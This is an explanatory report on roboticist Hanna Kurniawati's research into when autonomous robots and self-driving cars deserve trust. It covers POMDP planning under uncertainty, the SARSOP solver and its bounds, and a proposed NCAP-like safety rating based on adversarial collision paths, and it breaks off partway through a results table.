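# Hanna Kurniawati on when autonomous systems deserve trust

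## Who Hanna Kurniawati is and what trust is said to require

Hanna Kurniawati is a roboticist at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra who studies how autonomous systems should make decisions with incomplete information. These systems, such as robots and self-driving cars, choose their own actions with little or no human direction. Most of her work is on planning algorithms. A smaller part, along with some documents she helped write, deals with when people have good reason to rely on such systems. Three requirements emerge from this material: a system should represent and reason about its uncertainty, come with guarantees about how well it will perform, and be able to explain its decisions.

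### From a known world to an uncertain one

Kurniawati grew up in Indonesia, finished a computer science degree at the University of Indonesia in 2001 and took her doctorate at the National University of Singapore. Her thesis was on motion planning, which means getting a robot from one position to another without hitting anything. She told the podcaster David Kruse in *Hanna Kurniawati, Research Scientist in Robotics at University of Queensland* (2016) that the robots had many joints, like a mechanical snake that could wrap itself around part of a bridge to look for cracks. Each joint adds a dimension to the space the planner has to search, so the space may have thirty dimensions or even hundreds. Her method sampled positions at random and built a rough map of which ones connect. The problem is computationally hard even when the robot has perfect information about its surroundings and the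 effect of each movement, as the thesis assumed.

Her later work drops those assumptions. She stayed in Singapore as a postdoctoral researcher and then research scientist at the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology, and joined the University of Queensland in 2012. Singh, Pounds and Kurniawati's *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2012), a set of lecture slides from that October, describes everything in the course up to that point, including obstacle avoidance and motion planning, as the "wonderful world of 'perfect' robotics". It then reminds students that nothing is perfect in real life.

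ANU recruited Kurniawati in 2019, and two fellowships paid for a robotics laboratory. According to ANU's *Hanna Kurniawati to spearhead Autonomous Systems Research in Australia’s space tech*, her best-known result is SARSOP, an algorithm she and colleagues in Singapore published in 2008 that reduced the heavy computation needed for planning under uncertainty. It won a Test of Time award from the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2021. That year the Australian Research Council funded two of her team's projects, one on robots that monitor bridges, buildings and offshore rigs, the other on an AI co-pilot for rescue helicopters. The underlying ideas carry over from one machine to the next, but she said in ANU's *Robot co-pilots to make helicopter rescue faster, safer* (2021) that each new machine brings its own computational problems.

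In March 2023 her group, the RDL Lab, announced her appointment to a chair in system autonomy, intelligence and decision making at SmartSat, a government-funded Australian consortium for space research. She was also deputy lead of Humanising Machine Intelligence, an ANU project in which computer scientists worked with philosophers, lawyers and social scientists on how to choose values for automated systems and build those values in. Her role in that project may help explain why a specialist in planning appears in documents about ethics and regulation.

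On her own web page, Kurniawati describes her algorithms as having "applications in robotics and the assurance of autonomous systems". Engineers use "assurance" to mean evidence that justifies confidence in a system. It is not obvious how much importance to attach to her mention of it, because a nearly identical sentence she gave ANU for its article on the SmartSat chair ends at "applications in robotics", and her lab lists safety assurance last among seven lines of research.

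### The public record

There is little material on Kurniawati's views about trust outside the technical papers. She has given a few interviews and supplied quotations for university news articles, and abstracts or titles are available for several talks. There is also a project report on a safety rating for autonomous systems, and *Theory to Practice* (2024), a policy brief that Zena Assaad of ANU wrote with the support of nine workshop panellists, including Kurniawati. The brief summarises opinions from the workshop, so its positions are the group's and not necessarily hers.

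Nearly all of this concerns physical machines: underwater vehicles, inspection robots, helicopters and cars. She has occasionally spoken more broadly, as in the ANU article on her chair, where she called the 2008 work "just the tip of the iceberg" of AI's promise and mentioned that others had used her methods to find weak points in computer networks. These are hopeful asides, and she doesn't base any argument about AI in general on them.

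Trust is seldom the stated topic of her work, either. Her May 2025 keynote at ICRA, one of the main robotics conferences, was titled "Scalable Long-Horizon Planning in Non-Deterministic and Partially Observed Worlds". ICRA's *Keynote Sessions* (2025) lists it in the session on planning. A separate session on safety and formal methods included talks on verification and trustworthy collaboration.

### Where the three requirements come from

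Researchers on autonomous systems commonly name robustness under uncertainty, assurance through verification and testing, and explainability among the things that make a machine worth trusting. These three requirements come from separate sources and can't all be attributed to Kurniawati to the same degree.

Kurniawati has argued in her own name for the requirement about uncertainty. In the abstract for *Robust Decision-Making in Non-Deterministic and Partially Observable World*, an online seminar for the Australian Centre for Robotics in June 2022, she wrote that autonomous systems rarely work reliably outside a carefully structured factory floor. "The main reason is uncertainty", she wrote. A robot has to act without knowing exactly what its actions will do, with faulty sensing and an incomplete understanding of itself and its surroundings. She added that the technology for making good decisions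 under these conditions was still lacking. The abstract is about reliability, though, and doesn't mention trust.

*Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of a national robotics roadmap, is the clearest text on guarantees. Kurniawati is one of its 18 contributors. The chapter reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that operate under significant uncertainty, and calls the execution of a fixed task in a predictable setting automation. It calls for a robot's algorithms to come with "a useful guarantee of the quality of the solution", and with a guarantee of the time and memory needed to compute it. The second guarantee matters as much as the first in practice, because even a perfect plan for avoiding a ship is useless if the robot computes it too late.

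This passage closely matches Kurniawati's research, so she may well have drafted it, but the chapter does not say who wrote what. The chapter also gives reasons why such a guarantee could have limited value. Devitt and colleagues distinguish the algorithm from the software that implements it, the hardware that runs it and the complete machine. A good algorithm can fail if it is badly coded. Many current systems also test their actions in simulation before carrying them out, and the simulator may differ from the world. If users can change the software after sale, an assessment made before the sale no longer describes the machine they own.

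Explanation has the least support in these sources. The chapter criticizes operators who ask a regulator for an exemption because of an AI-based safety measure but do not explain how the measure works or show that it does. That criticism concerns what operators should explain, not what the machine should. The chapter comes closer to requiring explanations from the machine when it discusses a monitoring service that would repeatedly query a working robot about what it is doing and why. Kurniawati's own closest remark is about the 2008 algorithm, which she said helped a robot to decide well "while also being able to understand the consequences of its decisions". But a planner can predict the consequences of an action without being able to give a reason for it. These sources do not show that she personally thinks autonomous systems must explain themselves.

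### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, a willingness to depend on a machine and be exposed to harm if it fails. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, which it may have whether or not anyone believes so. A person can therefore trust a machine that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is. In *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Kate Devitt, the first-named contributor to the roadmap chapter, borrows a comparison from economics in which pessimists trust too little and miss opportunities, while optimists trust too much and get cheated. Calibrated trust is confidence that matches how reliable the system is.

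Assurance is supposed to connect the attitude of trust with the property of trustworthiness. Devitt and colleagues define it as "providing justified confidence" that a system will perform reliably and robustly. The word "justified" is important because people can easily be confident in a system without good reason.

A case study in the same chapter illustrates the gap. Researchers from an ANU institute interviewed scientists and technicians at the Australian Institute of Marine Science, which was considering automated systems to monitor the Great Barrier Reef. The staff had more confidence in data collected by divers than in automated data, and the researchers put this down partly to the diver simply being a person with lived experience of the reef. Some of that preference is reasonable, because an experienced diver can use common sense to catch a mistake, but some of it may have nothing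 to do with accuracy. The case study doesn't compare error rates, so it doesn't show whether the staff trusted the machines too little or about the right amount.

The requirements about uncertainty and guarantees concern the machine and what somebody can prove or measure about it. Explanation is a more awkward requirement. A truthful explanation could help a user see when to rely on a robot and when to step in, but a fluent, inaccurate one could raise the user's trust without making the robot any more reliable. Not everyone would require explanation. In *What does it mean for AI to be ‘trustworthy’?*, Assaad argues that trust in AI depends on how reliably and safely people can use it for its intended purpose, as with any other machine. If that is right, explanation matters only where it makes use safer or more reliable. Kurniawati has not endorsed this view.

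### How a robot can represent what it does not know

Kurniawati addresses uncertainty with a mathematical model called the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Her single-author review, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, explains the model. One of its first examples is an underwater vehicle that has to reach a goal without knowing the currents or its own exact position. This report uses a similar example, a small robot that inspects the piles under a wharf for cracks, in murky water where satellite positioning does not work.

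The state is the true situation, including where the robot is, how strong the current is, which pile it is facing and whether that pile has a crack. The robot never sees the state directly. An action is anything the robot can choose to do, such as swim forward a metre, turn, take a photograph or surface. The result of an action is uncertain because the current may carry the robot sideways. In the review's worked example, a robot on a grid that tries to move north reaches the intended cell eight times in ten and otherwise drifts into a neighbouring one. An observation is what the sensors return after an action, such as a sonar distance or a cloudy picture. Many piles look alike, so the same observation can come from different states.

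The robot cannot know the state, so it keeps a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the situations it might be in. For example, it might give a 60% chance to being beside pile 3 and a 40% chance to being beside pile 4, which has a ladder next to it. Its camera detects the ladder nine times in ten when it is there, and mistakes a shadow for a ladder one time in ten when it is not. If the robot takes a picture and detects a ladder, the chance that it is beside pile 4 rises from 40% to about 86%, so the robot is still uncertain but can quantify its uncertainty.

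A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. A sensible policy for this robot might be to photograph the pile for the inspection record if it is at least 95% sure which pile it is facing, and otherwise to move for a better view of a landmark. Looking for the ladder finds no cracks and uses battery, but it can still be the best action, because even a good photograph could send a repair crew to the wrong place if it is filed under the wrong pile. Nobody has to program the detour separately, because a POMDP accounts for the value of gathering information in the same calculation as the value of getting the job done.

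The POMDP combines these pieces. It lists the possible states, actions and observations, and gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another and the probability of each observation in each state. It also assigns rewards and penalties to outcomes. In the review's grid example, the robot loses one point for every ordinary move and ten for entering a hazardous cell, and gains ten for reaching the goal. "Partially observable" means that the state is hidden, and "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

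The roadmap chapter requires a robot to handle at least uncertain effects of actions, imperfect sensing, and missing information about the environment. A POMDP represents the first two directly, and it can often handle missing information by making the unknown fact part of the hidden state. In Kurniawati's example, a robot has to pick up an oil container without knowing how full it is, so it also holds a belief about the fullness. But a belief covers only the situations that the designers put into the model. If none of them thought of a drifting fishing net, the wharf robot will have no probability for one.

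An algorithm that finds a policy is called a solver. To evaluate an action, it has to consider all the observations that might follow, then the actions available after each of those, and so on. The possibilities multiply so quickly that computing the best policy exactly is intractable in general. The solvers that Kurniawati works on therefore look for a good policy instead of the best one. They start from the robot's initial belief and plan for only a sample of the beliefs it might come to hold.

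## Planning with what the robot does not know, and what can be guaranteed

In the podcast interview transcribed in Flyover Labs' *E70* (2016), Kurniawati said that roboticists usually build the best model they can of the robot's surroundings and of what each action does, then plan as though the model were true. She wanted the planner to take the model's errors into account. She argued that a robot that allowed for what it did not know could do its job with a less accurate model.

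She rejected two simpler ways of coping with error. One is to enlarge every obstacle on the robot's map, so that a small mistake about position doesn't cause a collision. In a busy harbour, the enlarged obstacles can block every route, and the robot stays put because everything is "just too crowded". She thought this method might work on orderly streets in California but would struggle in Jakarta. The other, at the opposite extreme, is to have the robot dodge things as they come, without planning ahead, but a robot that only reacts will never go out of its way to learn something it needs later.

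Kurniawati wanted something in between. Her planner gives a probability to each version of the surroundings the robot might face, and uses those probabilities to decide whether a path is safe enough or the robot should first find out more. She said that operations researchers already had the mathematics, but that it took far too much computation for a robot, and her work was to make it practical.

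This approach still needs a model. The engineer needs to know how often the sensor is wrong, though no longer whether something is in the way.

### The calculation

In her 2022 review, Kurniawati writes a POMDP as ⟨S, A, O, T, Z, R⟩, where S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the system from state s to state s′, Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Papers on solvers usually add the initial belief b₀ and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less and keeps the total reward finite.

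When the robot takes action a and receives observation o, its belief b changes to b′:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum predicts where the action has probably taken the robot. Multiplying by Z favours the states in which that observation was likely, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to one. The value of a belief is the most that the robot can expect to earn from it:

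V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

Here R(b, a) is the reward averaged over the belief. The rest is the discounted average value of the beliefs that might follow. The equation has no separate term for information, which adds value only by allowing better choices.

In an example with invented numbers, an inspection robot can take a detour or swim through a passage that is blocked with probability 0.2. The reward is 10 for getting through, −100 for swimming into a blockage, and always 2 for the detour. Before choosing, the robot may look once, which subtracts 1 from its total reward. Its sensor is right 90% of the time, whether the passage is clear or blocked. Rewards are not discounted.

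Going at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the detour, worth 2, is better. To value looking first, the robot has to consider both possible readings. The sensor will read "clear" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it does, the chance of a blockage drops from 20% to about 2.7%, and going is worth about 7.03. If the sensor reads "blocked", the chance of a blockage rises to about 69%, and the robot should take the detour. Looking first is therefore worth 0.74 × 7.03 + 0.26 × 2 − 1 = 4.72, the best of the three.

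The habits that Kurniawati criticised all do worse here. A robot that plans as if the most likely state were true goes straight in and scores −12. One that treats every possible blockage as a wall always takes the detour and scores 2. One that compares only immediate rewards does the same, because looking brings no reward by itself.

### SARSOP and its bounds

The illustration is easy because it has two states and at most two decisions. A robot on a ten-by-ten grid has a hundred possible positions, so its belief is a list of a hundred probabilities, which can take infinitely many values. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008) recalled in *SARSOP* that, not long before, the best exact methods could spend hours on problems with a dozen states.

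Earlier approximate solvers saved work by considering only beliefs that the robot could reach from its starting point, but many of those beliefs come up only if the robot chooses bad actions. SARSOP, short for Successive Approximations of the Reachable Space under Optimal Policies, tries to sample the much smaller set that the robot could reach by acting well. Knowing that set in advance would amount to having the solution, so the algorithm starts with a guess and improves it.

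It does this by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value. The lower bound comes from a policy the solver already has, and the upper bound can come from an easier problem in which the robot sees the true state. For the blocked passage, always taking the detour gives a lower bound of 2. If the robot could see the true state for free, it would go through when the passage was clear and take the detour otherwise, which gives an upper bound of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The value of the best real policy must therefore be between 2 and 8.4.

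SARSOP then repeats three steps. It samples a chain of beliefs, choosing at each one the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds at the starting belief. It then works back up the chain, tightening the bounds at each belief. Finally, it prunes any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. In the illustration, it could immediately discard the option of going at once, because −12 is less than the 2 from the detour. Once it had calculated that looking first is worth 4.72, it could discard the detour as well.

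The remaining gap between the bounds limits how much better any other policy could be. If the bounds at the initial belief are 4 and 5, the robot's policy will earn at least 4 on average and no policy could average more than 5, so the robot gives up at most 1 on average by using this policy. This is the kind of statement about solution quality requested in the roadmap chapter.

It doesn't guarantee a computing time, which was also one of the chapter's goals. Hsu, Lee and Rong showed in 2007, as Kurniawati and colleagues report, that getting close to the best value is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, even when the beliefs reachable under an optimal policy form a small set. The problem is much easier given a sample that covers that set, so SARSOP concentrates on finding one. Kurniawati concedes in the review that on most realistic robot problems, solvers that compute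 such bounds often stop before the gap between them narrows to the target size.

The guarantee also applies to an average. A robot that looks first still swims into a blockage on 2% of trips and totals −101 on those trips, while one that always takes the detour never totals less than 2. Someone responsible for a dangerous machine may care more about the worst case. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (2016), by other researchers, presents a method for maximising the average while guaranteeing a minimum. On one benchmark, the expected payoff was about 44.7 with the minimum set at 0, roughly 36 with minimums between 1 and 12, and 25 with minimums above 12.5.

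The 2008 results are old, but they explain SARSOP's reputation. On Tag, a simulated chase with 870 states, SARSOP reached an average reward of −6.13 in 6 seconds. HSVI2, one of the fastest solvers of the time, had reached only −6.40 after two hours. In another test, an underwater vehicle had to avoid rocks near its destination but could determine its position only along the top and bottom edges of the map. The good policy was to travel diagonally to an edge first, and SARSOP found a policy of that quality in 72 seconds, while HSVI2 took 720. SARSOP was slower on one of the six tasks, taking 400 seconds to HSVI2's 250, and all six were simulations. Researchers still use SARSOP off the shelf, as in *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026).

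### Planning while the robot is running

SARSOP computes a policy before the robot starts. Kurniawati's group has since worked mostly on online solvers, which choose an action for the current belief, update the belief after the robot acts, and plan again. These solvers typically represent the belief by sampled states and simulate many possible futures from it. This approach takes much less memory and can handle continuous quantities such as joint angles.

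The usual guarantee for an online solver of this kind is that it converges, which means that its estimates approach the right values as the number of simulations grows. But a robot with a second to plan must act on whatever the solver has found by then, and convergence alone doesn't establish how far that is from the best.

*Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (Kim and Kurniawati, 2025) presents PORPP, a solver that starts with a default way of choosing actions and penalizes departures from it. The penalty lets the solver average over sampled actions instead of comparing every one. The result becomes the next default, and the process repeats. Kim and Kurniawati prove a bound on the loss in performance that depends on the average sampling error across these repetitions, whereas earlier bounds usually depended on the largest error. This matters because an online solver takes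 few samples and will inevitably make large errors for some beliefs.

A second theorem bounds the loss, with a chosen probability, by the sum of three terms. Two of them shrink as the solver makes more updates. The third doesn't, because it depends on how well the sampled beliefs cover those the robot might reach. The bound is also loose. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first term alone exceeds the largest possible total reward until the solver has done about 3,000 rounds of updates. For the version that runs on a robot, the bound also requires the solver to keep returning to beliefs that an optimal policy would reach, which nobody can identify beforehand. So the theorem gives a reason to expect good behaviour, but an engineer could rarely use it to certify a particular decision. In tests, PORPP considerably outperformed other online solvers on two large problems, one of them a simulated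 helicopter emergency in Corsica that took about 150 planning steps.

In *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025) sped up planning by rearranging the PORPP calculation to run entirely on a graphics processor, with up to 60,000 simulated futures at once. On three benchmarks, their solver, VOPP, was at least 20 times as efficient as the leading parallel solver at finding near-optimal policies, and on some of them it was more than 100 times faster.

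In *Think Fast and Far*, Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) address tasks that require planning hundreds or thousands of steps ahead. Their solver, ROP-RAS3, uses a very fast conventional motion planner to generate whole candidate sequences of actions, then determines which ones still work under uncertainty. They ran each method 30 times on each task. The table shows the success rates of the best version of ROP-RAS3 and the best competing method.

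| Simulated task | ROP-RAS3 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze with few landmarks | 90% | 50% |
| Four drones catching a target that can teleport | 90% | 67% |
| Arm scanning a cluttered table, then reaching a cylinder | 80% | 27% |
| Arm moving cans aside to fetch one from the back of a shelf | 70% | 10% |

These are large improvements, but the arm still failed at the shelf task in nine of 30 runs, and each round of planning there took about nine seconds. Liang and colleagues also prove convergence only for a simplified version of the algorithm they tested, and it converges to the best policy for the problem with the penalty included, which may differ from the best policy for the original POMDP. In only a few trials, they also tested the solver on a real wheeled robot that had to get past a walking person. It went behind the person, while a robot following the motion planner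 alone bumped into them.

### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees are about the model, and they hold for the real robot only as far as the model is right. This is the most serious objection to relying on them. Suppose the sensor in the illustration misses 30% of blockages, but the solver still uses the 10% figure. It recommends looking first and puts the value at 4.72, with no gap between its bounds. The true value is 0.64, less than the detour's value of 2, and the robot hits a blockage on 6% of trips instead of the predicted 2%. More computing would not reveal the mistake. The newer solvers have the same weakness, because a program like VOPP runs all its thousands of simulations on one simulator supplied by the engineers.

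In the 2022 review, Kurniawati agrees that the probabilities and rewards are harder to specify than the rest of the model, and suggests estimating the errors conservatively, learning them from data, or both. But an engineer who assumed the 30% figure as a precaution would send the robot on the detour every time, and would lose 2.72 per trip if the sensor was as good as advertised. This caution causes a milder form of the problem with enlarged obstacles.

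Her main reply is that a policy can be good even when the model is inaccurate. She cites research in which the learned models often differed from the correct ones but the resulting policies performed well. In the illustration, looking first remains the best choice as long as the sensor misses fewer than about 23% of blockages. At 20%, the predicted value of 4.72 is far above the true value of 2.68, but looking first is still the right choice. A rough model may therefore be good enough for choosing actions but not nearly good enough for a guarantee. Kurniawati's reply is a convincing defence of POMDPs as a way to make robots more robust, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that people can tell from a computed bound how the robot will perform.

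According to the review, the hidden state can also include uncertain parts of the model, such as the sensor's miss rate, and the robot can then revise its estimates of them with experience. However, a straightforward version of this approach often produces a problem too large for existing solvers.

*On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023), by other researchers, keeps the problem manageable by limiting what the robot has to learn. In the paper, a wheeled robot brings tools to two people without knowing which of them works faster. The designers gave it a model of its own movements, so it had to learn only about the people, and it did nearly as well as possible after a handful of real attempts. But the designers had to decide beforehand what the robot would be unsure about.

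Building the model still takes some craft. In *Robot navigation through crowds*, a notice recruiting a student to try VOPP on a real robot, Kurniawati (2025) called the existing model of the problem preliminary and said there was "definitely room for improvements".

### Seven days of serving candy

The best evidence that a rough model can work in practice comes from a robot arm that served candy at two conferences in 2018 (Hoerger, Song and colleagues, 2019, *POMDP-Based Candy Server*). The arm had to find a cup that a visitor had put somewhere on a table, pick it up, scoop candy from a box and set the cup down without spilling. The researchers had not fully calibrated the camera, so its estimate of the cup's position was off by about 3 centimetres on average, roughly the radius of the cup. They relied on the planner to handle the error. Over seven days the robot made about 150 attempts and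 succeeded in more than 98% of them.

In a separate test with a stationary cup and no obstacles, a conventional planner that moved to the cup's most likely position and grasped succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts. The POMDP planner succeeded in all 20. It sometimes nudged the cup gently before closing the gripper, which reduced the uncertainty about the cup's position, although nobody had programmed that behaviour. Kurniawati's review draws on these results when it compares 100% success with a rough model to 35% without considering uncertainty. The conventional planner was a weak baseline, since it made one plan from one estimate. The test shows that a planner that ignores a 3-centimetre error can often fail. The group did not vary the POMDP's own probabilities, so the test doesn't show how wrong they could be before that planner failed too.

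Visitors also liked to move the cup while the arm was reaching for it. When the experimenters did this on purpose, up to six times in a run, the robot still succeeded at least 90% of the time. It relied on two compound actions that the engineers had written by hand, one that scanned and then approached, and another that scanned again after a failed grasp. Without them, the robot failed all five of its attempts, even though it had the same kind of belief about the cup. It could not plan far enough ahead to discover that another scan would help, so it never scanned.

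Two or three failures in 150 attempts is a fine record for a machine that hands out candy, since a failure meant a spilled or dropped cup. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

The group also tested the arm with one obstacle on the table and with three, and it picked up the cup in 19 of 20 runs in both setups. To keep the problem small, they had left uncertainty about the obstacles out of the belief and instead enlarged each obstacle by the average error, the shortcut Kurniawati criticised in the podcast. The arm knocked over a carton in both failed runs, which Hoerger and colleagues blamed on this conservative treatment of the obstacles.

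## Rating the safety of a finished system from outside

Counting failures is a practical way to test a robot that serves candy, but serious crashes are too rare to test a self-driving car that way. By the time a tester had seen enough of them, the car would be running different software. Kurniawati's group has instead proposed rating a car by how far a pedestrian or another driver would have to stray from a safe path before the car hit them.

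An ANU project developed the idea for the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme and delivered its report in March 2021. The project team also wrote practical guidance, the University of York's *2.1 System-level verification*, which argues for the idea from the buyer's point of view. Most research on the safety of autonomous systems is for developers, but buyers need to compare products. For ordinary cars they can use the star ratings of the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), best known for its crash tests. Those tests suit hardware, which changes over years, but software can change within days, and it is often unclear how an update affects the rare situations that end in catastrophe. The team also thought the existing tests of collision avoidance were easy to game, because developers who know the path along which the tester will drag a mannequin can prepare the car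 for it.

The team proposed retesting at least after every major update. Owners would leave the car at a station run like a car wash and collect the result 15 to 30 minutes later, or perhaps upload a copy of the software. Some might use a home kit, but they would need the skills of a professional tester, which the team put at a technical high school education plus a year of intensive training. Home results would also need strict certification if the machine worked mostly among people. Software could certify individual results automatically, and a certifier could inspect the testing software about once a year. Standards bodies would decide which test paths and what level of statistical confidence were acceptable. The team described the mechanism as "still in its infancy".

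Rating a car this way is harder than the car-wash comparison implies, because the station needs a working copy of the car's software and a simulator that can feed it realistic sensor data. Few owners could supply either, so the scheme would depend on the manufacturer's cooperation.

### What Euro NCAP tests now

The complaint about fixed tests was fair in 2021, but Euro NCAP, the European rating body, has since accepted much of it. Palao, Schram and colleagues concede in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that a system tuned to a narrow test can score well and still do worse under small, realistic variations. In their example of the new approach, a test in which the car ahead brakes used to have four cases and now covers eleven combinations of speeds and seven points of impact.

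Under the July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's protocol *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions*, a manufacturer predicts how its car will perform in every case, and the test laboratory checks a few at random. For a pedestrian crossing in daylight, the laboratory runs three tests from the standard range of cases and two from a harder range. It also picks one complication at random, such as a small change in the pedestrian dummy's speed, starting position or heading. According to Palao and colleagues, only around 10% of the score for frontal collisions depends on these complications, and about 80% still comes from the standard range.

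A manufacturer can no longer prepare for just one path, although it can read the list of variations in advance. For example, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets the varied speed for one crossing test at 8 km/h. CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing* reports plans to extend road testing to more driver-assistance systems in 2029.

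Part of the ANU team's criticism still holds, because the pedestrian dummy doesn't respond to the car. In crossing tests it must stay within 5 centimetres of its line, which makes the test repeatable but means the dummy can't simulate a pedestrian who hesitates when the car slows.

The criticism about updates also mostly holds. According to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, a rating normally remains valid for six or seven years. There is a precedent for revising one sooner, since Thatcham Research's *Latest Euro NCAP gradings show Nissan and Volkswagen are bringing high-performance Assisted* reports that the Polestar 2's assisted-driving grade rose from "moderate" to "good" after Polestar sent out a software update. But a manufacturer has much more reason to ask for a new grade after an improvement than after an update that might have made the car worse.

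### Finding the nearest collision

In *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars*, Cai Huang and Kurniawati (2021) begin by observing that a safe car leaves room for error, because a driver may react late or the road may be wet. If a car would have hit a pedestrian who crossed the road slightly differently, it avoided the collision by luck.

Their procedure is a black-box test, in which the tester observes the car's behaviour without access to its internal workings. The tester runs the car's software in a simulator and uses the results to fit a rough statistical model of how the car moves and responds. The tester then needs some safe paths for the adversary, the simulated pedestrian or vehicle that will try to hit the car. These paths can come from recordings of real people, a regulator or a planning algorithm.

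A POMDP solver next looks for a path that stays close to a safe one but ends in a collision. The pedestrian knows exactly where they are but not how the car will drive, whereas Kurniawati's other work deals with a robot's uncertainty about its surroundings. The unknown settings of the car's driving policy are part of the hidden state, so the pedestrian holds a belief about them and revises it as the car approaches. The reward is high for a collision, with a penalty that grows with distance from the safe path. Cai Huang and Kurniawati call such a path a kamikaze trajectory. The tester generates many of these paths and averages their distances from the safe ones.

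The distance is the Fréchet distance, which people usually explain with a dog on a leash. The owner walks along one path and the dog along the other. Each may change speed or stop, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. It depends on the largest separation, so two paths that match for 10 metres and end 2 metres apart have a distance of at least 2 metres.

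If Φ is the set of safe paths, Ψ(φ) the set of colliding paths found near a safe path φ, and |Ψ| the total number of colliding paths, the Safe-Kamikaze Distance (SKD) is

SKD = (1 ÷ |Ψ|) × Σ d(φ, ψ)

The sum runs over every safe path φ and every colliding path ψ found near it, and d is the Fréchet distance. For example, suppose the solver finds two colliding paths for each of two safe paths, at distances of 2.0, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.0 metres. The SKD is then 3.0 metres. A car with half those distances would have an SKD of 1.5 metres and leave people less room for error.

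### What the bound establishes

Cai Huang and Kurniawati also prove a bound on how often a colliding path will be very near a safe one. Let D be the distance for a randomly chosen pair of paths, δ its average and η a small distance. Then

P(D ≤ η) ≤ (Var(D) + 2ηδ) ÷ (Var(D) + δ²)

Var(D), the variance, measures how much the distances differ from one another. The proof uses the fact that a quantity that is never negative and has a high average can often be close to zero only if it varies a great deal. In the illustration the variance is 0.68, so the bound limits the share of pairs within half a metre to at most 38% for the first car and 69% for the second.

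These limits are loose because none of the invented distances is below half a metre. The theorem assumes that future paths come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, that everything happens in a bounded area, and that δ is the true average, not an estimate from a few runs. It also applies only to colliding paths that the solver finds. If the solver misses a closer colliding path, the calculated distance is too long and the car looks safer than it is.

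This is not quite a bound on the chance that a small change to a safe path causes a collision, although Cai Huang and Kurniawati describe it that way. A pedestrian may have a colliding path half a metre away and still stray half a metre in another direction without harm.

They propose publishing the average without the variance, for two reasons. The first is that the variance is harder to estimate, which is true. The second is that testers can make it as small as they like by sampling more paths, which looks like a mistake. More samples make the average more precise, but they don't make the distances themselves more alike. Suppose one car always leaves 3 metres, while another leaves 0.2 metres half the time and 5.8 metres the other half. Both have an SKD of 3, but the bound on the share of pairs within half a metre is 33% for the first car and 64% for the second. A buyer who saw only the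 SKD would not know that they differed.

### The 2021 experiments

Cai Huang and Kurniawati tested the rating in a scenario where a pedestrian crosses a single-lane road at 2.5 metres a second. They began with nine simple car controllers. Each drove at 30 km/h and braked when the pedestrian came within a set distance, which ranged from 50% to 115% of the car's nominal stopping distance. A controller that brakes earlier should be safer, so they knew the correct safety ranking in advance.

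They used five safe paths from recordings of real pedestrians and five that a planner had generated. For each safe path, they produced 100 colliding paths. The SKD rose with the braking distance on both sets of paths, as it should. This was a fairly easy test, because the pedestrian's planner already had each controller's braking distance and its model left out only some of the random error. The missing error made a difference for the car that braked latest, which hit pedestrians at almost the same rate on both sets, 79% and 80%, but had two SKDs that differed by more than 0.5.

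Those collision rates also show that a pedestrian's "safe" path is safe only with the car used to record or simulate it. A pedestrian who followed such a path in front of a car running the most aggressive controller was usually hit.

The next test used a machine-learning controller in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. It hit nobody in 500 runs on either set of paths. Its SKD was 2.31 on the generated paths and 5.70 on the recorded ones. The strongest argument for a measure of distance is that it still gives a result when there are no collisions to count. But the same controller's ratings differed widely, and the paths may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers had also changed the modelled car's size and dynamics to fit the recordings. Two cars' SKDs are comparable only if everything else about the tests is the same, which is why the York guidance asks for standard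 paths.

Each simulation took less than 11 seconds, including the time to generate a safe path. At that speed, 500 simulations would take about an hour and a half if run one at a time, but a four-core desktop computer could finish them in under 25 minutes. The car-wash comparison is based on this estimate.

### A more capable adversary

The rating can only be as good as the search for colliding paths. Ang and Kurniawati improved this search in *A POMDP Approach for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars* (2024) with a solver called Constraint-Aware Tree (CAT).

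The adversary has two conflicting aims, to hit the car and to stay near the safe path. Combining them into one score would require someone to choose a weight for each, so CAT instead considers ten corridors of different widths around the safe path. If the adversary leaves a corridor, the attempt in that corridor ends with a penalty. CAT estimates the chance of a collision in each corridor and takes the best action for the narrowest one in which that chance is high enough. A single search is enough, because any path that fits inside a narrow corridor also fits inside a wider one.

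Ang and Kurniawati compared CAT with ABT, an earlier solver that Kurniawati helped develop, and with STRIVE, a machine-learning method that learns from safe traffic and then searches for collisions. They used 327 scenes from nuScenes, a set of real traffic recordings from Boston and Singapore. The table leaves out 20 scenes in which STRIVE's collision involved breaking traffic rules, such as driving across a road divider.

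| Method | Computing time | Scenes with a valid collision | Average distance from safe path |
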